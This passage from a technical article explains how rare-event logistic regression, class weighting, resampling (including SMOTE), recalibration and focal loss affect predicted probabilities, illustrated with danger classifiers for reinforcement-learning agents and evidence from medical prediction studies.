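Wang also proves that an engineer can keep all the positives and only a random sample of the negatives without losing precision, as long as the sampled negatives still far outnumber the positives. The intercept then needs the odds correction, because danger is more common in the sample than in the full data. If the two numbers are similar, the error is larger but still shrinks as 1/√n₁. In a simulation with 100,000 examples and about 400 positives, keeping roughly 500 negatives lost a good deal of precision, while keeping more than 10,000 gave almost the same precision as the full data.

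King and Zeng suggest collecting no more than two to five negatives per positive when each one costs money. In the table above, five per positive raises the standard error by a quarter. That increase may be acceptable to a researcher who has to code each case by hand, but an agent's log records safe steps with almost no effort. Li, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, note that extra negatives can still improve the estimate, although they do not change the rate at which the error shrinks. Half-and-half batches like those of Intrinsic Fear can still use the extra negatives, since each batch draws a fresh sample of safe states.

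Copying the positives adds no information and can lose some. Wang analyses a scheme in which each positive gets a random number of extra copies, m on average, and the training loss gives each copy less weight to compensate. This multiplies the variance by

1 + m / (1 + m)².

The loss is greatest at m = 1, where the variance rises by 25%, as it would if 20 of the 100 failures were thrown away. Chance gives some failures more copies than others, so a few of them dominate the fit. The loss becomes small when m is very large, because the numbers of copies even out. Giving every failure the same number of copies would avoid the loss, but the classifier would still have only 100 failures to learn from.

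### When only the average failure counts

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, asks what happens if the number of positives stays fixed while the negatives grow without bound. The intercept falls towards minus infinity, as it must when danger becomes ever rarer, but the slopes settle at finite values. They solve the equation

average of x over the safe steps, each weighted by e^(βx) = x̄,

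where x̄ is the average of the features over the recorded failures. Nothing else about the failures enters the equation. If a single feature follows a normal distribution among safe steps, with mean μ₀ and variance σ², the solution is

β = (x̄ − μ₀) / σ².

Owen illustrates the limit with one failure at x = 1 and safe examples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The formula gives a slope of 1, and the fitted slope was 1.57 with ten safe examples, 1.07 with 100 and 1.0003 with 100,000. Adding safe examples makes the estimate stable but not accurate, because a different single failure would have produced a different slope. Since x̄ is an average over the failures, its precision depends on how many there are.

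The same thing happens in real data. Owen took records of 29,812 chemical compounds, 608 of them active against a biological target, and replaced all 608 with a single example at their average. The fitted model barely changed apart from its intercept, and its log-odds had a correlation of 0.9999 with those of the original.

The slope approaches its limit only if safe steps lie on every side of the average failure and extreme values among the safe steps are not too common. It also needs more safe steps to get close when failures look very different from them. A formula in Goldman and Zhang (2022), *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, implies that a million safe steps typically bring the slope within about 0.002 of its limit if the average failure is one standard deviation from the average safe step. At three standard deviations, the gap is about 0.3.

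Relying on the average failure is harmless when the failures form one cluster, but it can make the classifier miss them when they do not. For example, suppose a robot can fall forwards or backwards, and its tilt x in safe steps follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Of the 100 dangerous steps, 50 have a tilt of +3 and 50 have a tilt of −3. The average tilt of the failures is therefore x̄ = 0, which is upright, so the slope is zero. The classifier gives every step the same score, 0.0001, which is correct on average but gives no warning of either kind of fall.

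An uneven split is worse for the less common type of failure. If 90 failures are at a tilt of +3 and ten are at −3, their average tilt is 2.4, and so is the classifier's slope. Because most of the failures are forward falls, the classifier rates leaning backwards as exceptionally safe. At a tilt of −3, it puts the odds of danger about 1,300 times lower than for an upright robot, and the score is about four in a billion. Yet only about 6,200 safe steps have a tilt below −2.5, so roughly one step in 600 there is dangerous.

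More safe steps cannot fix this, because a model that is linear in x cannot assign high danger to both low and high values of x. Adding x² as a feature would help, since its average is 9 among the failures and 1 among safe steps. A neural network may learn such a feature itself if it has enough failures of both types. Owen suggests sorting the failures into clusters, fitting a separate regression to each and pooling the results. The regression for backward falls would then have ten failures to learn from.

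### Losses that escape the limit

Owen's result is partly due to the cross-entropy loss. For a dangerous example with score q, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − q as the log-odds increase. When danger is very rare, q is close to zero for nearly every failure, so this rate is close to 1. A badly misjudged failure therefore gets about the same weight as a mildly misjudged one, and the failures affect the slopes only through the sum of their feature vectors.

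Glasserman and Li (2021) prove in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* that other losses have the same limit whenever the rate grows more slowly than exponentially as the log-odds fall. If the rate grows like e^(−a × log-odds), with a between 0 and 1, the limit depends on where each failure lies. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers into one, uses such a loss with a = 1/2.

For the robot with 90 forward and ten backward falls, Glasserman and Li's equation with a = 1/2 gives a slope of about 0.66 instead of 2.4. The odds at a tilt of −3 are seven times lower than for an upright robot, rather than 1,300 times lower. The error is smaller, but the backward falls still look safer than standing upright. With an even split between the two types, the slope is zero under these losses too.

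If the log-odds are linear in the features, all the losses in this family lead to the right slopes given enough data, so the choice of loss matters most when the linear model is wrong. Glasserman and Li argue that ordinary logistic regression suits thresholds with few false alarms, while a larger value of a suits thresholds that must catch nearly all the positives. Their tests on simulated data and mortgage defaults supported this. They also report an earlier finding that when logistic regression includes a penalty on large slopes, a common defence against overfitting, the slopes shrink to zero as negatives accumulate.

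### Ten crashes are not two hundred failures

Wang's theorem assumes that the examples are independent, but frames from the same crash are not. If a log holds ten crashes and the engineer labels the last 20 frames before each as dangerous, the training set has 200 positives from only ten independent crashes.

Owen's limit makes the cost easy to calculate, because the slopes depend on the average of the positives, and correlated examples make an average less precise. If any two frames from the same catastrophe have a correlation of r, and frames from different catastrophes have none, the average of the 200 frames is as precise as an average of

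200 / (1 + 19r)

independent ones. The table applies the same formula to longer windows and to more catastrophes.

| Data | Frames labelled dangerous | Effective number, r = 0.5 | Effective number, r = 0.9 | Effective number, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 catastrophes, 20 frames each | 200 | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 catastrophes, 40 frames each | 400 | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| 20 catastrophes, 20 frames each | 400 | 38 | 22 | 20 |

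Recording twice as many crashes doubles the effective number of examples, but labelling twice as many frames per crash barely increases it. Standard software treats all frames as independent, even those from the same crash. If the correlation between frames from the same crash is r = 0.9, the software would report a standard error about a quarter of the correct size.

The extra frames show how a crash develops, which a classifier needs to learn to raise an alarm early, but they provide little information about crashes that start in other ways. For the same reason, all frames of one catastrophe should go into either the training set or the test set. If they are split between the two, the classifier can correctly flag a test frame merely by recognising a crash it saw in training.

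### The bias that King and Zeng correct

With only ten independent failures, the estimates are also slightly biased. King and Zeng explain why with a single feature that is higher in dangerous cases. The many safe examples cover almost the full range of safe values, including the highest, but the few dangerous examples rarely include the mildest cases, so the lowest dangerous value in the data is nearly always higher than the true minimum. Training then sets the boundary too high and underestimates the danger of cases that fall between the two groups.

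For a simple model with one feature whose slope is known, King and Zeng give an approximate formula for the bias in the intercept. When positives are rare, it comes to about

bias ≈ −1 / (2n₁).

With 100 failures, the bias lowers the estimated odds of danger by about 0.5%, and with ten, by about 5%. A general method estimates the bias in every coefficient and subtracts it.

A second correction allows for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. When the probability is close to zero, raising the log-odds increases it by more than lowering them by the same amount reduces it, so its average over the plausible values is higher than the best estimate. For small scores, the correction multiplies the score by about 1 + v/2, where v is the variance of the log-odds. In the obstacle example, with ten failures and an obstacle close in five of them, v is about 1/5 for steps near an obstacle, so the score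 rises by about 10%.

These corrections need care when the goal is a calibrated score, because log-odds that are right on average can still give probabilities that are wrong on average. With no features, logistic regression gives every step the score n₁/n, the observed share of dangerous steps, which is already right on average. The first correction raises it to about (n₁ + 0.5)/n and the second to about (n₁ + 1)/n. With ten failures, the two together raise the score by 10%. Chance alone typically makes the observed rate wrong by about 32% with that many failures, so the small number of failures causes more error here than the bias does.

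King and Zeng also tried a method by the statistician David Firth that removes the bias during training, and its results nearly always differed from those of their own method by less than half a percent. Firth's method has the advantage that it works even when a straight boundary separates all the failures from all the safe steps. Ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution in that case, because larger slopes always fit the training data better.

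### When there are more features than failures

Such perfect separation is common when a classifier has hundreds of features, as the last layer of a neural network does. Wang's theorem does not cover this case, because it keeps the number of features fixed as the number of failures grows. In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) study data in which the number of features, d, is comparable to the number of examples, n. They assume that each class forms a round normal cluster and that the two centres are 2s standard deviations apart.

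When a straight boundary can separate the classes, further training of a logistic regression turns the boundary towards the one with the widest *margin*, the distance κ from the boundary to the nearest training examples. Lyu and colleagues compare the raw scores of this classifier, before any conversion to probabilities, on training and test data. For each class, the test scores follow a normal curve, part of which lies on the wrong side of the boundary. The training scores follow a *rectified* version of the same curve. If the sign of the score is set so that higher means more clearly correct, then

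training score = max(κ, normal score).

The classifier raises the score of every training example that would have fallen below κ to exactly κ. It does this by exploiting accidental details that new examples do not share. Its false-negative rate on the training set is zero, however many future failures it will miss.

Rectification affects the rarer class more. Lyu and colleagues show that the average squared distance training can move the scores has an upper limit proportional to d/n. Because this average covers all the examples and few of them are positives, training can move every positive a long way without exceeding the limit. The widest-margin boundary therefore ends up closer to the true centre of the positives than to that of the negatives, and more new positives fall on the wrong side. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and 15% positives, rectification moved more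 than half of the positives' curve.

The researchers found the same shape in three real data sets, using existing neural networks to turn the images and texts into features:

| Data | Features | Training examples | Share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity in two types of blood cell | 2,000 | 953 | 20% |
| Photographs of deer and dogs | 512 | 555 | 10% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 6,377 | 2% |

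Even the film reviews have a base rate 200 times that of the million-step log. With so many safe steps, the log may not be perfectly separable. In that case, the theory predicts a smoother distortion, in which training shifts the scores towards the correct side without concentrating them at one value.

### What margin rebalancing repairs

A common remedy is *margin rebalancing*, which requires the positives to lie τ times as far from the boundary as the negatives. Lyu and colleagues tested it in simulations with 100 examples and 200 features. Without it, the false-negative rate rose towards 100% as positives became rarer, while the false-positive rate fell towards zero. With the best τ, very roughly √(1/π), where π is the fraction of positives, the two rates were equal.

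The paper proves that, for separable data, rebalancing leaves the slopes unchanged and only shifts the intercept, by (τ − 1)/(τ + 1) times the original margin. Rebalancing therefore has the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold, so an engineer who already chooses the threshold separately gains nothing from it. The proof covers only a linear classifier on fixed features, and rebalancing could have other effects in a network that learns its features at the same time.

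Another theorem in the paper shows when the shift is enough. It describes data in which positives become rarer as the number of features grows. Its conditions look complicated, but the total number of examples drops out when they are rewritten in terms of the number of positives:

- If n₁ is much larger than d/s², both error rates approach zero even without rebalancing.
- If n₁ lies well between d/s⁴ and d/s², both rates approach zero with a suitable τ. Without rebalancing, the classifier misses nearly every positive.
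- If n₁ is much smaller than d/s⁴, the classifier does no better than guessing, whatever the value of τ.

With 2,000 features and s² = 10, the two boundaries are at about 20 and 200 positives. These are only orders of magnitude, but they show why it matters to count failures correctly. One hundred independent failures would fall in the middle range, where a better threshold fixes the classifier. If the 100 positives are frames from five crashes, the effective number may be as low as five, which is too few for any threshold to help.

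Margin rebalancing does not calibrate the scores. Lyu and colleagues converted the raw scores to probabilities in simulations with 1,000 examples, 500 features and s = 1, using the best τ each time. The rarer the positives, the further these probabilities exceeded the observed frequencies, partly because shifting the intercept to equalise the error rates raises every score. Lyu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the probabilities grows with imbalance, but the evidence that calibration itself gets worse comes from the simulations. These results assume a single cluster of positives, so they do not cover a robot that can fall both ways.

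## What reweighting and resampling do to the predicted probability

When failures are rare, engineers usually make them count for more in training. They multiply the loss on dangerous examples by a class weight, discard safe examples or add copies of dangerous ones. These methods tend to raise the predicted probability of danger, and in simple cases a formula gives the exact increase.

### The odds correction

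With a class weight of w, the cross-entropy loss on one example becomes

loss = −w × y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q).

For a group of similar steps with true danger probability η and score q, the average loss is −wη log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is

−wη / q + (1 − η) / (1 − q),

which is zero when

q = wη / (wη + 1 − η).

Without a class weight (w = 1), this gives q = η. The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

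q / (1 − q) = w × η / (1 − η).

The weight multiplies the odds of danger by w, so it adds log w to the log-odds, which statisticians also call the *logit*. To get the true probability back, an engineer subtracts log w from the logit of the score. This is the *odds correction*, and it is the same as calculating

η = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

Many software libraries offer "balanced" class weights, which give the two classes the same total weight. In the million-step log, with 999,900 safe steps and 100 dangerous ones, each dangerous step gets 9,999 times the weight of a safe one. A step with a true danger probability of 0.0001, the average for the log, then gets a score of 0.5. A step with a true probability of 0.001 gets about 0.91, and one with 0.1 gets about 0.9991.

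The steps still rank in the same order, so a blocker can use these scores if its threshold accounts for the weight. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 1/(1 + w), where w is the weight. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) proves a similar theorem for resampling, which shows how to change the proportion of negatives so that an ordinary classifier makes the best decisions when one kind of error is worse than the other.

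After the correction, small errors in high scores become large relative errors in the probability of danger. With w = 9,999, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 0.01 and a score of 0.999 to about 0.09, so a difference of 0.009 in the score changes the probability about ninefold.

### The effect on the fear penalty

Resampling the examples has the same effect as weighting them. If training uses all the dangerous steps but only a randomly chosen share s of the safe ones, the odds of danger in every group of similar steps rise by a factor of 1/s. Intrinsic Fear draws half of each training batch from a danger buffer and half from a safe buffer. If the two buffers held the steps of the million-step log, this would multiply the odds by 9,999.

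Intrinsic Fear subtracts λq from the agent's learning target. The table compares this penalty with the penalty a calibrated score would give, using λ = 40 from the hill game.

| True danger probability η | Score q | Penalty with a calibrated score | Penalty with half-and-half batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.09 | 0.0004 | 3.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 36.4 |
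| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.4 | 39.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.9991 | 4 | 40.0 |

When the danger is far below 0.0001, the penalty is roughly λwη, as if the fear factor were 400,000. The penalty levels off near 40 once the danger is well above 0.0001, so the agent has almost no reason to prefer a step with a danger of 0.001 to one with a danger of 0.1.

A smaller λ cannot fix this. With λ = 0.008, an average step would get the right penalty of 0.004, but a step with a true danger of 0.1 would get a penalty of 0.008 instead of 4.

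Lipton and colleagues prove that using a perfect danger model reduces the agent's reward only slightly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger, the agent loses at most λε in reward per step. With ε = 0.0001 and λ = 40, the loss is at most 0.004 per step. But the proof assumes that states outside the danger zone have no penalty. If each ordinary step has a penalty of 20 and a fatal step has a one-time penalty of 40, an agent that doesn't discount the future does better by dying at once than by continuing to play.

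The hill game avoids this problem because the player's position shows whether the edge is near. Most states have a true danger of almost exactly zero, so multiplying their odds by 9,999 leaves them near zero. The problem arises in states that look the same whether or not a catastrophe follows, which are common when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

The odds correction would restore the right proportions, but λ would need retuning. With w = 9,999, the scores of 0.1 to 0.5 that gave a gradual warning in Cart-Pole would become probabilities of 0.00001 to 0.0001. At λ = 40, the penalties would then be too small to matter.

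The correction also has to change as the agent improves. In half-and-half batches, a state's score depends on how common it is among dangerous examples compared with safe ones, not on how common danger is overall. Suppose the base rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, but the dangerous states and the safe states each look the same as before. The scores stay the same even though the true odds of danger are now about a hundred times lower, so the right value of w rises from 99 to 9,999.

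A moderate weight has a milder effect. In the driving system of Qu and colleagues, the class weight of 20 turns a collision probability of 0.01 into a score of about 0.17, which raises the penalty from half a point to 8.4 points.

### Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE

*Random undersampling* discards safe examples at random until the two classes are the same size. In the million-step log, this leaves 100 safe steps and 100 dangerous ones. *Random oversampling* keeps all the safe examples and draws dangerous ones repeatedly until the classes match, so each dangerous step appears about 9,999 times. Both methods multiply the odds of danger by 9,999.

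SMOTE, short for *synthetic minority oversampling technique*, creates new dangerous examples instead of copying old ones:

1. For each dangerous example, the algorithm finds the nearest other dangerous examples, usually five.
2. It picks one of these neighbours and takes the difference between the two examples, feature by feature.
3. It multiplies the difference by a random number between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the original example.

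The new example lies on the line between two real ones, and the algorithm labels it dangerous. This gives the classifier more varied examples than exact copies would, but the label is only a guess. If a robot's log contains many forward falls and only four backward falls, each backward fall has only three others near it, so two of its five nearest neighbours are forward falls. Some of the new examples will therefore lie between a backward fall and a forward one, and will show a robot standing upright but labelled dangerous.

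The odds correction is exact only if resampling changes the mix of the two classes without changing the distribution of examples within each class. Random undersampling and oversampling meet this condition on average, but SMOTE does not. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested the correction on five public data sets with 1.9 to 70 negatives per positive. It measured *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap, across ten score ranges, between the mean score of the test cases in a range and the share of them that are positive. For gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, the error was 0.090 after SMOTE alone and 0.096 after SMOTE with the odds correction. On one data set, the correction raised the error from 0.035 to 0.082.

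An engineer can also sample safe steps unevenly. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) shows that it is better to keep more of the safe examples that look dangerous, because they carry more information. Let s(x) be the probability of keeping a safe example with features x. The log-odds of danger in the sample are then too high by −log s(x). The method adds this amount to the model's log-odds during training and leaves it out when predicting, so the model learns the true log-odds. For example, an engineer might keep every near miss and 1% of the uneventful steps. The correction is then zero for near misses and log 100, or 4.6, for the rest. Wang and colleagues prove that this estimator is at least as precise as one that weights each example by 1/s(x), and they applied it to over 300 billion records of clicks on web content.

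### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have tested resampling most thoroughly, because doctors act on predicted risks. They often report a *calibration intercept*, which they find by fitting the following equation to test data:

log-odds of the event = a + log-odds of the score.

The intercept a is about zero if the scores are right on average and negative if they are too high. By the odds formula, balancing the classes should give an intercept of −log w.

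In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' ovarian cancer study, the training data held 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours, so w is 4.2 and the predicted intercept is −1.44. The standard model's intercept was 0.06 without resampling, and with resampling it ranged from −1.32 after SMOTE to −1.50 after undersampling. Resampling therefore made the scores too high. It did not improve the ranking, since the area under the ROC curve was between 0.79 and 0.80 in every case.

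Resampling raised the share of cancers caught at a threshold of 0.5 to between 69% and 75%, but lowering the original model's threshold to the base rate of 0.19 did about as well. This follows from the formula, because a score of 0.5 on balanced data corresponds to a true probability equal to the base rate. The inflated scores would also have led to unnecessary referrals. At thresholds of 0.3 or more, using the models trained on resampled data was worse than referring nobody, once the researchers counted the harm of false alarms.

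Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 patients, three to 24 predictors, and events in 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. They generated 2,000 training sets for each scenario and tested the models on 100,000 new cases. At a 1% event rate, the formula predicts an intercept of −4.6, and the median intercepts after resampling were −4.5 or lower. No form of resampling reliably improved the ranking, and undersampling often made it worse.

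These were all logistic regressions. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the test to six algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines. They trained each one with no resampling and with four kinds of resampling, then compared the 30 resulting models in 18 simulated scenarios with event rates of 50%, 20% and 2%. On average, no model trained on resampled data was better calibrated than the same algorithm trained on the original data. They found the same pattern in records from a Boston intensive care unit, where they trained on 976 patients, 166 of whom died within 90 days, and tested on 33,122 others. Every model with an imbalance correction overestimated the risk of death.

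The effect on ranking varied more. At a 2% event rate, all four kinds of resampling improved the ranking of support vector machines and random forests. They worsened it for XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting) and for two algorithms that already balance the classes internally. For logistic regression, only undersampling noticeably changed the ranking, and it made it worse.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained published risk models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. The area under the ROC curve changed by a median of −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. The table compares some of the intercepts they report with the formula's prediction.

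| Task and model | Share of positives | Predicted, −log w | No resampling | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
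| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The prediction is close for logistic regression and undersampling. In the last row, it is much too large for oversampling and SMOTE, so applying the odds correction there would make the scores far too low. A flexible model can fit repeated examples so closely that extra copies change little.

Resampling clearly improved ranking for only one model, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its ROC area from 0.88 to 0.91, but its precision-recall area fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Predicting the base rate of 1.85% for every case would have given a Brier score of 0.018.

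### How far recalibration repairs the scores

The simplest correction is to estimate the shift from data with the natural mix of classes, instead of calculating it from w. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues fitted a new intercept on the original training data and left the rest of the model unchanged. In the simulations, the median intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03. The exception was ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors after undersampling to about 25 events and 25 non-events, where the training itself failed.

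Changing the intercept shifts every logit by the same amount, so it cannot correct scores that are too spread out. The *calibration slope* measures this spread. It is the factor that the logits must be multiplied by to match the observed frequencies, and a slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. In these simulations, SMOTE often lowered the slope, as did oversampling to a lesser extent, probably because training counted copied or synthetic cases as new evidence.

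Carriero and colleagues also tried refitting the intercept. This necessarily removed the average error, because they fitted the new intercept on the test data. The slopes did not change, and models trained on resampled data were rarely better calibrated than models trained on the original data. The journal version (2025) still concludes that recalibration could not always correct the miscalibration. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) objects that studies of this kind leave out more flexible methods, such as *isotonic regression*, which fits a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies.

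Liu's experiments support the objection. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error of gradient boosting trained with SMOTE from 0.090 to 0.026. Across both kinds of tree model, SMOTE followed by recalibration had a lower calibration error than the models trained without resampling. But Liu did not recalibrate those models, so the comparison does not show that SMOTE was worth using. SMOTE raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.850 to 0.867, but after recalibration, which used 30% of the training data, it fell to between 0.846 and 0.848.

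Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, found a flaw in another common repair. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the score as its only feature:

log-odds of danger = β₀ + β₁q.

If the classifier has learned the undersampled data perfectly, the true relation is

log-odds of danger = log s + log(q / (1 − q)),

where s is the share of safe examples kept. No choice of β₀ and β₁ can turn the first equation into the second, so Platt scaling cannot calibrate a perfect classifier. It still brings the scores down, which may hide the problem. Using the logit of the score as the feature solves it, since β₀ = log s and β₁ = 1 are then exactly right. Ordinary Platt scaling can work when the classifier pushes its scores towards 0.5 in a particular S-shaped way. For general use, Phelps and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve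 to the logit.

The odds correction needs no extra data, but it assumes that the classifier has learned the resampled data well. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) tested such a correction for random undersampling and oversampling, in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well.

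Fitting a correction also uses up failures. Suppose an engineer sets aside 20 of the log's 100 dangerous steps to estimate a new intercept. If those steps are independent, the intercept's standard error is about 1/√20, or 0.22, so the corrected odds are typically off by about 25%. This error is small compared with a factor of 9,999, but 20 dangerous steps are far too few to estimate a whole calibration curve.

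Undersampling can do damage that no later step can repair. On a data set with 34 positives and 70 negatives for each positive, it left Liu's models with about 50 training examples, and the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the increase to the small training set, because a balanced random sample of the same size gave almost the same error. But that sample was also half positives, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the class mix. An error of 0.395 means the scores averaged about 0.41 when 1.4% of cases were positive. The class mix alone could explain most of the error if the features carried little information.

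### Why class weights fade in neural networks

The weighted-loss formula assumes that some dangerous and safe steps look alike, so that the classifier has to compromise between them. A large neural network can often tell all its training examples apart, and then it doesn't have to compromise.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They varied the class weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks with different weights gave the same label to 82% of the test pictures, compared with 78% for networks with the same weights and different random starting points.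 The effect of the weights also disappeared when they trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, but for the most extreme weights this took over 100 passes, and engineers usually stop after three or four.

The explanation starts from *separable* data, which a classifier can divide without error. On such data, larger parameters always lower the loss, so training never reaches a minimum. For a dangerous example with a large positive logit z, the weighted loss is approximately

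w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w)).

The weight therefore has the same effect as lowering z by the fixed amount log w. As training continues, z grows without limit, so this shift matters less and less. In a linear classifier, the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends only on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove that when a linear classifier is trained on separable data, the weights affect how fast the boundary approaches its final position but not where it ends up. If the data are not separable, the weights have a lasting effect similar to changing the intercept. They also show that the approach can be very slow, because their bound on the remaining distance shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

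Anything that stops the logits from growing preserves some of the weights' effect. Early stopping does this, as does L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters. *Dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the size of the parameters, and it did not preserve the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, did preserve some of it, though they could not establish why. They point out that a class weight's influence then depends on the strength of the regularisation, which engineers choose for other reasons.

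Removing examples works differently from weighting them, because it changes where the training data lie. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network assigned more test pictures to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated these experiments on a smaller scale and found that the effect of the weights faded after about 230 passes. Weighting did not correct imbalances of up to 16 to 1 between pictures of the two animals, even with L2 regularisation.

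Tree models can show a similar effect. In Liu's tests, class weights raised the average calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.058. Liu concludes that altering the data causes the harm and reweighting the loss does not, but duplicating examples and weighting classes change the loss in the same way on average. A likelier reason is that the random forests grew their trees until almost every branch held a single class, so the share of positives in such a branch is 0 or 1 whatever the weights. This may also explain why random forests stayed well calibrated after oversampling in many of Carriero and colleagues' simulations.

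The weight's effect can fade during training, which makes the odds correction risky for a danger classifier. Suppose a network trained with w = 9,999 gives a new step a score of 0.9, and the weight no longer has any effect. Subtracting log w from the log-odds anyway turns the score into 0.0009, so a serious danger looks negligible. Assuming that the effect has gone is equally unsafe, because Byrd and Lipton tested weights only up to 256, and the effect of a larger weight takes longer to fade. An engineer therefore has to measure the shift on data with the natural mix of steps.

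### Class-balanced losses and logit adjustment

Researchers have also tried to choose better weights. The *class-balanced loss* of Cui and colleagues (2019) assumes that each further example of a class adds less information than the last. It divides the loss on each class by an "effective number" of examples,

(1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β),

where n is the number of examples in the class and β is slightly below 1. With β = 0.9999, the log's 100 dangerous steps count as about 99.5 and its 999,900 safe steps as 10,000. The weight on dangerous steps is therefore about 100 instead of 9,999, and the scores are inflated much less.

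*Logit adjustment*, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, does not reweight the examples. It adds the log-odds of the base rate, −9.2 in the million-step log, to the network's output during training. If the engineer keeps adding it after training, the score estimates the true probability. Without it, an average step scores 0.5, as with balanced weights.

Both methods amount to a fixed shift in the logit, so on separable data their effect on the boundary should fade in the same way. Margin rebalancing, which Lyu and colleagues studied later, avoids this because it fixes the ratio of the two margins, and a ratio keeps its effect however large the logits become.

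### Whether to rebalance at all

Two studies of class imbalance disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that "outcome imbalance is not a problem in itself", while Lyu and colleagues call margin rebalancing crucial for limiting the loss of accuracy on the rarer class. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used at most 24 predictors, and their models missed events mainly because a threshold of 0.5 was too high. Lyu and colleagues studied data with about as many features as examples, where overfitting harms the rarer class more, but the margin rebalancing they analyse is equivalent to changing the threshold. Neither study found that rebalancing a logistic regression improves its ranking.

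For large data sets, theory also gives little reason to choose one method over the other. Menon and colleagues prove in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (2013) that, under mild conditions, moving the threshold and balancing the loss both lead to the best possible balanced accuracy as the data grow.

Rebalancing can improve the ranking when the model is too simple for the data. A straight boundary cannot follow a curved one, so it misclassifies some points, and the weights determine which ones. In Vo's experiments with two interlocking crescents of points, the weights permanently moved the boundary of a logistic regression, while a small neural network separated the crescents whatever the weights.

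Rebalancing can also help algorithms that rank poorly when positives are scarce, as Carriero and colleagues found for support vector machines and random forests. *Restoring balance* (Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues, 2024) derives exact formulas for support vector machines on data with many features. It finds that mixing undersampling and oversampling improves performance, and that the effect depends on the imbalance, the statistics of the data and the measure of success. The benefit is less certain for other modern classifiers, which often do as well without rebalancing as with SMOTE, according to the survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025). The survey also notes that researchers still lack a theory of when rebalancing helps.

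The lowest base rate in the medical studies was 1% in simulations and about 1.9% in patient data, far above one in 10,000. The formula should still hold at lower rates if its assumptions do, but the evidence on ranking may not carry over. The random forest that gained from undersampling had nearly four million blood-sugar readings, of which about 68,000 were low, so plenty of data remained after balancing. Balancing the million-step log the same way would leave only 200 steps.

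## What focal loss does to the predicted probability

A class weight treats all safe steps alike, however obvious they are. *Focal loss* instead sets the weight of each example by how well the classifier already handles it. If p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, then

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p.

For a dangerous step, p is the score q, and for a safe step it is 1 − q. The first factor shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, and the strength γ controls how fast. The second factor is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With γ = 0, the first factor is 1 and the formula is plain cross-entropy.

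### How it silences easy negatives

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced focal loss for object detection, the task of finding and naming the objects in a photograph. The aim was a fast detector that classifies about 100,000 candidate boxes per image in a single pass. Only a few of these boxes contain an object. With a standard loss, each empty box adds little to the total, but together the empty boxes outweigh the few that contain objects.

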